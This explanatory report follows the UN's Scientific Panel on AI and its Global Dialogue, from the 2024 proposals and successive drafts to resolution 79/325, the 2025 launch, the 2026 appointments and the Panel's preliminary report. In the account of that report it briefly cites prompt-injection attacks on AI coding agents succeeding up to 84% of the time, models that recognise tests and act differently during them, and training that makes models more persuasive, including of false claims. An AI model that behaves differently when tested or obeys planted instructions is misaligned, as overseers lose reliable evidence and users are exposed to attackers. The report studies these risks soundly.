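# The UN's Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance

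## From the 2024 promise to an agreed text

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance (the Dialogue) on 26 August 2025. The Panel's 40 experts publish a yearly assessment of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can make binding rules. Their founding document is the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which diplomats cite as resolution 79/325.

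The Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each. Under the UN Charter, it can set up UN bodies, assign tasks to the Secretary-General (the head of the UN's staff), and approve the UN's budget. But it can only make recommendations to governments, so no Assembly resolution can oblige a state to regulate AI or a company to open its models to UN experts. Diplomats usually aim to adopt texts by consensus, meaning that no state asks for a vote. A state that dislikes a text may still stay quiet, so consensus does not show that every state supports it. Any state can call for a vote, but it cannot block a text that the majority supports. On the morning the Assembly created the two AI bodies, the United States called a vote on an unrelated text about the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The United States lost the vote 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according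 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The largest bloc in the AI talks was the Group of 77 and China, 134 developing countries that negotiate jointly. Iraq spoke for the Group in 2025 and Kenya negotiated for it, according to the G77's 26 August *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). The Group had enough votes to pass a text alone. But if the countries with the leading AI companies had voted against the panel, it would probably have had little money and less cooperation from those companies, so both sides had reason to bargain.

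Governments were already discussing AI outside the UN, at AI summits organised by the host governments. The first was at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The summit declarations have no legal force. The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes this warning alongside the declaration's hopes for prosperity and peace. The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

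### The advisory body's report and the Global Digital Compact

The member states got the idea of a UN panel and a UN dialogue from a group of outside experts. The Secretary-General convened this group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024.

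Much of the case for involving the UN rested on a count of the countries missing from other AI initiatives. The members checked which countries had joined each of seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group. The count deliberately left out UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, so it measures exclusion from initiatives that richer states started rather than from every discussion of AI.

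Two of the report's seven recommendations became the Panel and the Dialogue. For the Panel, the Advisory Body pointed to existing scientific bodies, chiefly the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. Governments have a formal place in both. In the IPCC, volunteer scientists assess published research, while governments sit in the plenary, elect the bureau that steers the work, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The radiation committee, which the General Assembly set up in 1955, consists of states that each send scientists.

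The Advisory Body proposed a panel with the same task but without government representatives, and warned against copying any of these models directly. The panel would have 30 to 50 experts serving in a personal capacity, some nominated by states and others self-nominated. They would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports when new risks emerged, but would not necessarily do their own research.

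The proposed dialogue would meet twice a year. States would compare their approaches to governance, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily share serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. The Advisory Body likened the relationship between the panel and the dialogue to that between the IPCC and the UN climate conference. This overstates the dialogue's authority, because governments at the climate conference make decisions under a treaty and no such treaty exists for AI. The members knew their proposal was modest, and wrote that AI might one day require monitoring, verification and enforcement, but left those functions for later.

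On 22 September 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Its AI chapter, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, committed them to both bodies in two short clauses. The Panel would be multidisciplinary, with "balanced geographic representation", and the Dialogue would take place alongside existing UN meetings. The clauses did not specify the number of experts, who would choose them, or what the Dialogue would produce. To settle those questions, the states asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The President appointed the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor José Gómez Hernández and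 Maritza Chan Valverde. The Compact also scheduled its own high-level review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

### Who would choose the experts

The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* calendar lists three consultations with member states before the first draft, on 17 January, 19 February and 14 March 2025. At the first, the G77 asked that the Dialogue have a "strong intergovernmental foundation". By February the G77 had a full design for the Panel using the IPCC's structure, with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and independent scientists in working groups under them. It also wanted the Panel to commission new studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly for developing countries.

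On 28 February the co-facilitators instead circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which had no government plenary and put a selection committee in charge of an open nomination process. On 14 March the G77 replied that it "strongly rejects" such a committee. It argued that the Panel needed "political legitimacy" as well as scientific credibility, and that this required separate, clearly defined roles for states and scientists. The argument has some merit, because a government that has helped elect a body's leadership finds it harder to disown the body's findings. An independent committee could also easily have looked like one more group that excluded the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count.

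Civil society groups saw the opposite danger. In a letter of 4 April, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven organisations and three researchers asked for a Panel "fully independent and free from political influence", with safeguards against companies as well as states. They feared that a state-centred model would undo two decades of non-governmental participation in UN digital policy and could help legitimise repressive practices. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes how China had worked with the Group on the Global Digital Compact to promote state-centric governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference. The signatories conceded that the Panel would need political buy-in to succeed, which is close to the Group's own premise, but they differed from the Group in proposing to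 secure it by grounding the Panel in human rights law.

The zero draft, the first complete text, came out on 19 March and proposed a committee for each camp. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, the Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 and the Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40. The experts would have set the research areas, appointed the working group chairs and overseen every publication. The Advisory Committee would have "contributed", so states would have had little authority despite electing twice as many members. The signatories of the April letter objected that it was unclear how much weight the larger committee's contribution would carry, and that it might be used to "mediate or neutralise" the findings.

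After five readings, the co-facilitators issued a first revision, Rev1, on 15 May. It proposed a single Panel of 40, chosen by a new Independent Appointment Committee of 20, as CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) sets out. Ten committee members would be state nominees and ten the Secretary-General's appointees, so that neither side had a majority. A "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the Assembly, would elect the state nominees. It would meet twice a year, hear from the Panel, give it input and decide where and when the Dialogue took place. Governments would have gained a standing UN forum on AI, though it could comment on the Panel's reports but not approve them, whereas the IPCC's plenary approves that body's reports. They gained less on appointments, since Rev1 again proposed a selection committee, two months after the Group of 77 and China had rejected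 one.

Rev1 also narrowed the Panel's task, with much less argument. In the zero draft, the task had included AI's "capabilities" and the identification of "model biases", as quoted in comments on the draft by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation (ICC 2025). From Rev1 onward, the Panel was to synthesise and analyse existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts, and not to commission studies as the Group had hoped.

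Rev2 followed on 4 June. It also dropped the appointment committee and replaced the Plenary with one exchange a year between the Panel and the Assembly. Under this version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and submit a "closed list" of 40 names to the Assembly, which would appoint them. Voters normally accept or reject a closed list as a whole, so the Assembly would have formally appointed the Panel, but the Secretary-General would have chosen its members. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) also notes a new condition that the Panel's report be non-prescriptive, meaning that the experts could inform policy choices but not recommend one.

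The preamble also gained a reference to the "non-military domain". Strictly, the phrase described the Global Digital Compact, not the two new bodies, but critics read it as a limit on both bodies, and Rev3 soon made that limit explicit.

Almost no one who commented publicly on Rev2 liked it. Global Partners Digital, a London-based digital rights group, called it "a clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published on 17 June. The group had welcomed the independent committee, and now saw a state-led appointment process, a smaller place for outside groups in the Dialogue, and a military exclusion that might shield systems with both civilian and military uses. Its phrase "purely state-led" overstates the change, since the list would have come from the Secretary-General and anyone could have been nominated.

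The same article reports that the Group of 77 and China had said it could not support the draft. The Group wanted arrangements that put states first and helped developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. The article comes from an organisation that opposed the Group's position, but the text of Rev2 helps explain the refusal. Rev2 left out the elected bureau and the government plenary, and its agenda for the Dialogue covered capacity-building, the Group's first priority, only with the words "capacity gaps".

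Three weeks later the co-facilitators moved towards the Group. Rev3, the United Nations text issued on 24 June, expanded those two words into a clause on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills, and added a paragraph on UN agencies' capacity-building work. The Panel would now update the Assembly up to twice a year. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists further changes that served independence more than state control. Candidates now had to disclose conflicts of interest, which Rev2 had only encouraged, and UN employees could not serve. Rev3 also dropped the word "closed" from the description of the list.

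### A declaration or a summary

Rev3 also reopened the dispute over what the Dialogue should produce. Since February, the Group of 77 and China had said that the Dialogue should lead to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. The group wanted two tracks, one in which governments led on policy and one in which companies, academics and civil society discussed technical and ethical questions. In March it refused even to call the tracks "connected". It had explained in January that putting the Dialogue on an intergovernmental footing would keep states' priorities "central to its outcomes".

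The signatories of the April letter did not want the Dialogue to produce a negotiated outcome. They argued that states already negotiated texts on AI in the General Assembly and other UN organs, and that another venue would duplicate that work. The Dialogue's purpose was to bring people affected by AI into direct contact with people developing it. Global Partners Digital repeated in June that the Dialogue should avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes".

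A declaration would have had no more legal force than a chair's summary, so the two camps were not arguing about binding law. Two co-chairs can write a summary on their own authority, and a government that dislikes it can ignore it. Governments negotiate a declaration line by line, and their diplomats quote it to one another in the next negotiation. Chatham House makes the general point that norms can be powerful without being binding. That gave the Group a reason to want an agreed text, and it gave groups that would be excluded from the negotiations a reason to fear one.

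The co-facilitators changed the Dialogue's planned outcome in nearly every draft. The zero draft provided for a co-chairs' summary. Rev1 added informal consultations, to be held whenever the Dialogue met in New York, on a declaration for the Assembly to adopt. Rev2 dropped the declaration, kept the summary, and added a chapter on AI governance to the high-level review. Under Rev3, the Assembly would adopt a separate resolution on AI governance before that review. Rev4, issued on 17 July, restored the declaration, but it would now be produced through "intergovernmental negotiations" and be open to endorsement by companies and civil society. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identifies this as the main substantive change.

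### The silence procedure and the last changes

In a letter to all missions in New York, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called Rev4 the "final draft" and placed it under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day, 18 July. The text would count as agreed unless a state objected before the deadline.

Yet a fifth revision followed. The blog page *ai governance cooperation* (2025), which reproduces the UN's list of documents, dates it to 1 August. The most likely explanation is that at least one state broke the silence, but no published source names the state or gives its reasons. The President of the General Assembly then submitted the draft that the Assembly adopted on 26 August. The adopted draft differs from the United Nations text of Rev4 in a few places, all on the two disputed subjects.

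| | Rev3 (24 June) | Rev4 (17 July) | Resolution 79/325 (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result to follow the Dialogues | Assembly resolution on AI governance | Negotiated declaration | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |
| Who leads the talks | Two co-facilitators whom the Assembly President appoints | Co-facilitators of the high-level review | Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027 |
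| Nominations by member states | Due consideration, along with other nominations | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Limit on Panel members | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |

The phrase "common understandings" in the August text was already in Rev4, which called for "a declaration reflecting common understandings". The final edit removed the declaration but kept the common understandings. In the same paragraph, "negotiations" became "consultations". States must still try "to agree", which a co-chairs' summary would not require, but the UN General Assembly did not specify what form an agreement would take.

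On appointments, the text moved the other way, and governments recovered the right to have their nominees considered. Rev3's mention of "other nominations" was not restored, although the open call remained. Under the double limit, the United States and China can each have at most two of the 40 seats, despite their weight in AI research, and the same limit applies to any one company or university.

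On the day of adoption, the Group of 77 and China listed its priorities: capacity-building first, then a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework. The August changes served its aim on nominations but weakened the Dialogue's outcome. This looks like a trade, and it does little to identify who objected in July, since states on either side could have found something in Rev4 to reject.

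## What the resolution set up, and the September 2025 launch

### Who sits on the Panel and what it may write

Under Resolution 79/325, anyone can apply to join the Panel through an open call with published criteria, and governments can also put forward candidates. The Secretary-General then recommends a list of 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The drafters removed the word "closed", but the list still has exactly as many names as there are seats. Members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent a government or an employer. When choosing whom to recommend, the Secretary-General has to weigh expertise in AI and related fields, a range of disciplines, and the balance of regions and genders. Candidates should also come from countries at different levels of technological development.

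The limit of two members per nationality restricts the United States and China to two seats each and means that the Panel must include at least 20 nationalities. Even with 40 different nationalities, at least 153 of the 193 member states would have nobody on it. Britain's delegate told the Assembly on 26 August that the limit "does not create national entitlements or country slots", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Iran's delegate wanted the selection to stay "firmly under the authority of member states". The resolution partly satisfies both, giving governments' nominees "due consideration" but letting the Secretary-General pass over any of them.

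Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The UN General Assembly did not bar people with such interests or require the UN to publish the disclosures. Employees of AI companies can therefore serve, although employees of UN agencies cannot. A practical argument for including company researchers is that the companies building the most advanced systems hold much of the knowledge about them. But outsiders can't judge a member's independence without knowing the member's interests.

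The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Each year they publish one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Dialogue. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly and "hear views" from governments. Governments can criticise the Panel's work at these sessions, but they cannot approve or amend the report.

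The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may find, for example, that a common safety test misses certain dangerous behaviour, but it may not tell governments to require a better test. This restriction makes it harder for a government to dismiss the science as disguised regulation. The drawback is that small ministries without AI specialists must work out policy from the evidence themselves.

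A yearly report may also come too late. In 2024 the Advisory Body proposed quarterly digests and special reports on new risks, but the resolution includes neither. It allows "thematic briefs", but the wording places them inside the annual report, so it is unclear whether the Panel can publish one separately when something urgent happens. Chatham House doubts that the new bodies can keep pace with the technology and asks whether they could warn of a looming catastrophe.

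### Two days a year for seven themes

The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides. The resolution lists seven themes: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; gaps in capacity between countries; AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications; the compatibility of different governance approaches; the protection of human rights; ways to keep AI systems transparent, accountable and under human supervision; and software, data and models that anyone can use. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, so much depends on the two co-chairs who set the agenda. The President of the General Assembly appoints them for each Dialogue, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

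Each Dialogue is held alongside an existing UN event. In 2026 that was the AI for Good Global Summit, which the International Telecommunication Union runs in Geneva. In 2027 it will be a forum on science, technology and innovation in New York. The programme includes a plenary for governments and other participants, a segment for senior government figures, the Panel's presentation and thematic discussions. Chatham House supports attaching the Dialogue to existing meetings because this reduces duplication and makes it easier for companies and civil society to attend. It also notes that Geneva and New York are expensive to reach, and that participants from developing countries may struggle to get visas.

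After each Dialogue, the co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also seek "common understandings" on priority areas for international AI governance, to feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Companies and civil society groups can contribute, but the consultations are between governments.

The resolution asks states to agree on the substance of AI governance only in these common understandings, and governments disagreed about them as soon as they had adopted it. The United States told the Assembly that such an agreement was unnecessary and would make it harder to keep the Dialogue a place for "open and frank discussions". Iran complained that the Dialogue would not produce a negotiated outcome every two years. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, the common understandings may be too general to guide anyone.

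Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, see the Dialogue as valuable mainly because it puts more than 100 countries, most of them left out of earlier initiatives, on an equal footing with the rest. Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, though she wrote in a personal capacity. Mishra and Manger also praise the resolution for giving both bodies explicit mandates, timelines and outputs, where UN texts often settle for vague commitments. They criticize the wait until 2026 for a first full session, which they call "an eternity in AI timelines", and the limited role of civil society.

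### Money, military AI and the missing end date

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". It also encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, for example to pay the travel costs of participants from developing countries. The UN must make these contributions public.

Just before the adoption, the UN Secretariat read out a cost estimate of $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. The estimate left out travel and living expenses, which the Secretariat assumed donors would pay, and any meetings whose format was still undecided. The Secretariat added that it might ask for more money for 2026, and that its ability to carry out the work would depend on available cash, including voluntary contributions. Britain called the lack of full clarity on costs "regrettable".

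The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies is mainly responsible for supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. According to Mishra and Manger, it has only a handful of secured posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding. Chatham House reports that some of this money may come from technology firms. Publishing the contributions lets outsiders see who pays, but the resolution does not cap how much one donor can give. Mishra and Manger want clear criteria for vetting donors so that companies cannot buy political influence. But the UN had few alternatives to voluntary funding, because it was already cutting staff and its members were not offering a larger budget.

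Neither body may address military AI. Russia stressed this limit on 26 August and argued that existing forums, especially a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, already cover the military questions. Excluding the subject also kept one of the most politicised parts of AI policy out of the negotiation. Chatham House notes that the limit is difficult to apply to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The resolution excludes AI "for military purposes", so the test seems to be how people use a system rather than what it can do. On that reading, the Panel could study how criminals might misuse a commercial model to plan a cyberattack, but not how an army uses the same model.

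The resolution also leaves open how long the two bodies will last. It has no expiry date, and under its final paragraph the Assembly "may" consider and decide on their continuation during the high-level review. It does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The Assembly appointed the Panel's first members in February 2026, so a full three-year term would run past September 2028, when the session that holds the review ends.

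Chatham House describes the new arrangement as "mostly powerless", short of money and unable to enforce anything, but also as the world's most inclusive forum on AI. These judgements are connected, because the bodies' lack of authority made it easier for governments with opposing aims to accept them. The statements at the adoption show how far apart those aims were.

### Adoption without a vote

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August. Nine delegations then explained their positions.

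Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Iraq said the Group was "pleased to join consensus" and called the text a balanced foundation for cooperation. It warned other states not to mistake the Group's flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. Iran, a member of the Group, was blunter in its own statement, regretting that the text had "largely disregarded" those priorities. It listed the government plenary, states' central role in nominations, the negotiated outcome and fellowships for developing countries.

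Denmark, speaking for the European Union, also joined the consensus with reservations. It said the negotiation had been "tougher than expected" and the EU was "not entirely satisfied" with the result. The EU had wanted a scientifically independent Panel and a Dialogue open to more than governments, and it expected both bodies to become useful quickly. It also argued that the agreement showed the UN could still respond to new technology.

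Two states "dissociated" themselves from the resolution, which put on record that they did not accept all or part of it but did not stop its adoption. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had from the 2024 Pact for the Future. The United States dissociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals and to gender, and recorded its view that the Panel was a "non-binding" scientific process.

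The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft of resolution 79/325 in 2025, and the American delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for steering it to consensus. Some commentary describes the United States as the sponsor, with 123 co-sponsors. That commentary appears to confuse the text with resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which the Biden administration led and which resolution 79/325 cites. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later put the number of co-sponsors of the 2024 resolution at 120.

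### The Security Council debate of 24 September

World leaders arrived in New York four weeks later for the Assembly's high-level week. On 23 September, President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that he hoped the UN could play a "constructive role". So the administration was open to some work with the UN on AI.

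The next day, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired an open Security Council debate on AI and international peace and security. The 15-member Council can make decisions that bind all states, but at this meeting governments only gave speeches. The debate covered military AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, a far stronger measure than any the UN was seeking for civilian AI.

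Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the International AI Safety Report, told the Council that scientists still did not know how to design AI systems that reliably follow instructions and do no harm. Earlier that week, he and some 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had called for international "red lines", or agreed limits to prevent unacceptable AI risks. Bengio said that countries that do not trust one another would need technology to verify any such agreement, as they do for nuclear weapons. Policymakers and members of AI safety institutes from several countries, including China, discussed possible red lines at AI Safety Connect, another event that week. No American officials spoke there, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*.

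China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue and backed a central role for the UN in governing AI. He promised 200 training and capacity-building programmes for developing countries. He also condemned "unilateralism and protectionism" and what he called high fences around a small yard. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets this as a reference to American export controls.

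Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke next. In a sentence widely quoted in news reports, he rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". In the same debate as Bengio's warning, he dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. He also offered American AI technology to allies and trade partners who wanted to build their own systems. The UN transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), shows that Ma spoke before Kratsios. NBC News Clone's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, a reposted NBC News report, places Ma's speech immediately after Kratsios's, which makes it look like a reply.

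### The launch of 25 September

The Dialogue's launch meeting followed on Thursday afternoon. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) told participants that member states had agreed AI was "too important to be left to just a privileged few". Klare (2025) notes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that military uses were off the agenda.

In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (2025), Guterres presented the UN's plans as three pillars: policy, science and capacity. The Dialogue was the policy pillar and would complement existing work at the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations. The Panel was the science pillar, and he opened the call for candidates that day. Capacity meant developing countries' access to computing power, data, research and training. The Group of 77 and China, the bloc with the most votes,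 cared most about this pillar but had got less on it than on the other two. Guterres announced no new institution for capacity, but promised to begin consultations on a voluntary Global Fund for AI Capacity Development.

Guterres also called the Panel "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine". "Evidence engine" fits its task of synthesising research, but an early-warning system would need to work faster than a body that reviews existing studies and reports once a year.

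CSIS reports that the United States did not attend the launch, but Microsoft and Meta did. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about private investment in AI infrastructure for countries that lack it. Meta supported cooperation between governments and companies, and encouraged other countries to follow the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both companies had commercial reasons to attend, since governments that want AI infrastructure are potential customers. Their attendance also gave the Dialogue some contact with the American AI industry despite the US government's absence.

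Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told NBC News that the American description of the UN as moving into AI regulation was "a misrepresentation". He said regulation would stay with sovereign states. The resolution gives neither body any regulatory power.

### Why Washington let the resolution pass

The American and Chinese positions followed from different plans for gaining influence. According to CSIS, the Trump administration wanted American technology to spread so widely that its standards would become the global ones in practice. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and being open to Chinese influence. Rules agreed at the UN would get in the way of that strategy. China had the opposite incentive, because consensus among many countries would dilute American influence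 and support for the UN won it goodwill in the developing world. China's motives here are inferred from its public conduct, but the inference fits Ma's speech, which combined offers of training with an attack on trade barriers.

It is harder to explain why the United States allowed the resolution through in August and attacked global governance in September. CSIS describes the September speech as a sharp break with earlier American policy. Much of that break had already appeared on 26 August, when the American delegate preferred sovereignty to "global governance" and rejected attempts by global bodies to gain "undue influence" over AI. The delegate also warned that broad overregulation "incentivizes centralization" and "stifles innovation", and Kratsios used the same words a month later. The American position was therefore largely the same in both months, and the matching language suggests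 that officials drew on a common text.

In its August statement, the United States addressed particular clauses and interpreted the Panel as harmless. Kratsios spoke about global governance in general and mentioned neither the Panel nor the Dialogue. Read literally, his speech rejected a kind of control that the resolution does not create, so it did not contradict the decision to let the resolution pass. But the administration also stayed away from the launch, and later in the session it told the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

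No published document explains why the American delegation did not call a vote in August. The most likely explanation is that the United States saw little to gain from one. It could not have defeated the text, the Panel had no binding powers, and a formal statement was enough to record its remaining objections. Staying in the consensus also left it able to try to influence the two bodies later. Fear of standing alone does not fully explain the decision, because the same delegation called a vote on the Commonwealth of Independent States that morning and cast the only vote against. However, a defeat on AI might have mattered more to a government that presents itself as the leader in the field, and it would have given China an easy diplomatic success.

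That restraint ended in February 2026, when the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

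## The first year of work: appointments, reports and the Geneva meeting

### Forty experts and a recorded vote

Guterres opened a call for candidates at the September 2025 launch, and it drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General's list of 40 people included 19 women and 21 men, with 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States had two members each, the most that resolution 79/325 allows, and 156 member states had none.

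Members' nationalities do not reliably show where they work. Aleksandra Korolova, for example, counts as Latvian but teaches at Princeton, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The limit on seats therefore restricts the number of American citizens on the Panel more than the influence of American institutions.

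The American delegate requested a recorded vote when the list reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. She registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She thought the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the UN meeting summary, the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2 (the United States and Paraguay), with 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote.

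Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the 40 names together, Ukraine could not vote against just one of them.

The British delegate urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The resolution had left nearly all of this open. Governments set such rules for the UN's climate panel, but Oweke notes that the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write the rules and apply them. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (July 2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues found no public method for reaching conclusions when members disagree.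 As of early December 2026, the Panel did not appear to have published any working rules.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Ressa is a journalist who has worked on disinformation and press freedom. She co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize.

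### A preliminary report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The members had worked on it for about three months, in more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day in-person meeting in Madrid in April. They organised their findings into seven domains.

| Domain | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and future trajectories | The top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. |
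| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, with an existing care network providing follow-up treatment. |
| Economy | Young American workers in occupations exposed to AI saw relative employment fall by roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect. |
| Security, systems and environment | Attackers who hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read succeeded in up to 84% of attempts. |
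| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and its false claims can persuade as well as true ones. |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects. |

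The Panel's central warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards. One of its main pieces of evidence is a study of AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision. The study found that the length of certain software tasks that agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The researchers measure length by the time a human expert would need, although some descriptions call it complexity. Over a year, the length grows slightly more than threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. The Panel expects that, if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

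A second theme is the concentration of AI computing power and development. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. A few companies therefore make most of the decisions about safeguards and when to release a model, and most governments lack the technical staff to check them.

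These two problems lead to what the Panel, citing the International AI Safety Report, calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make important decisions, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may miss their chance to act. Better research alone would not remove the delay. Developers design many of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the data that governments see. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. The Panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and suggests monitoring AI systems after their release and reporting incidents. It does not specify how much evidence is enough for a government to act.

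Guterres went further at the launch. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said, according to UN News (2026). The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, but it came close in places. It wrote that action is needed on AI agents and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That is an awkward suggestion from a UN body, although the Panel presented the platform as an addition to existing forums.

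The Panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and it documented disagreement in the published research better than disagreement among its own members. It set the American and Danish employment studies side by side, and its forecasts of AI's economic effects range from under 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It also listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and how much AI helps people misuse biology. But the members described the text only as a "broad consensus" that none of them had to endorse in full, so readers cannot tell which findings the 40 members disagreed about or how many dissented.

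The Panel had not followed up with a full report by early December 2026. Its "next annual report" will inform the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The word "next" suggests that the UN counts the July document as the first of the annual reports the resolution requires.

### The brief on losing control of AI agents

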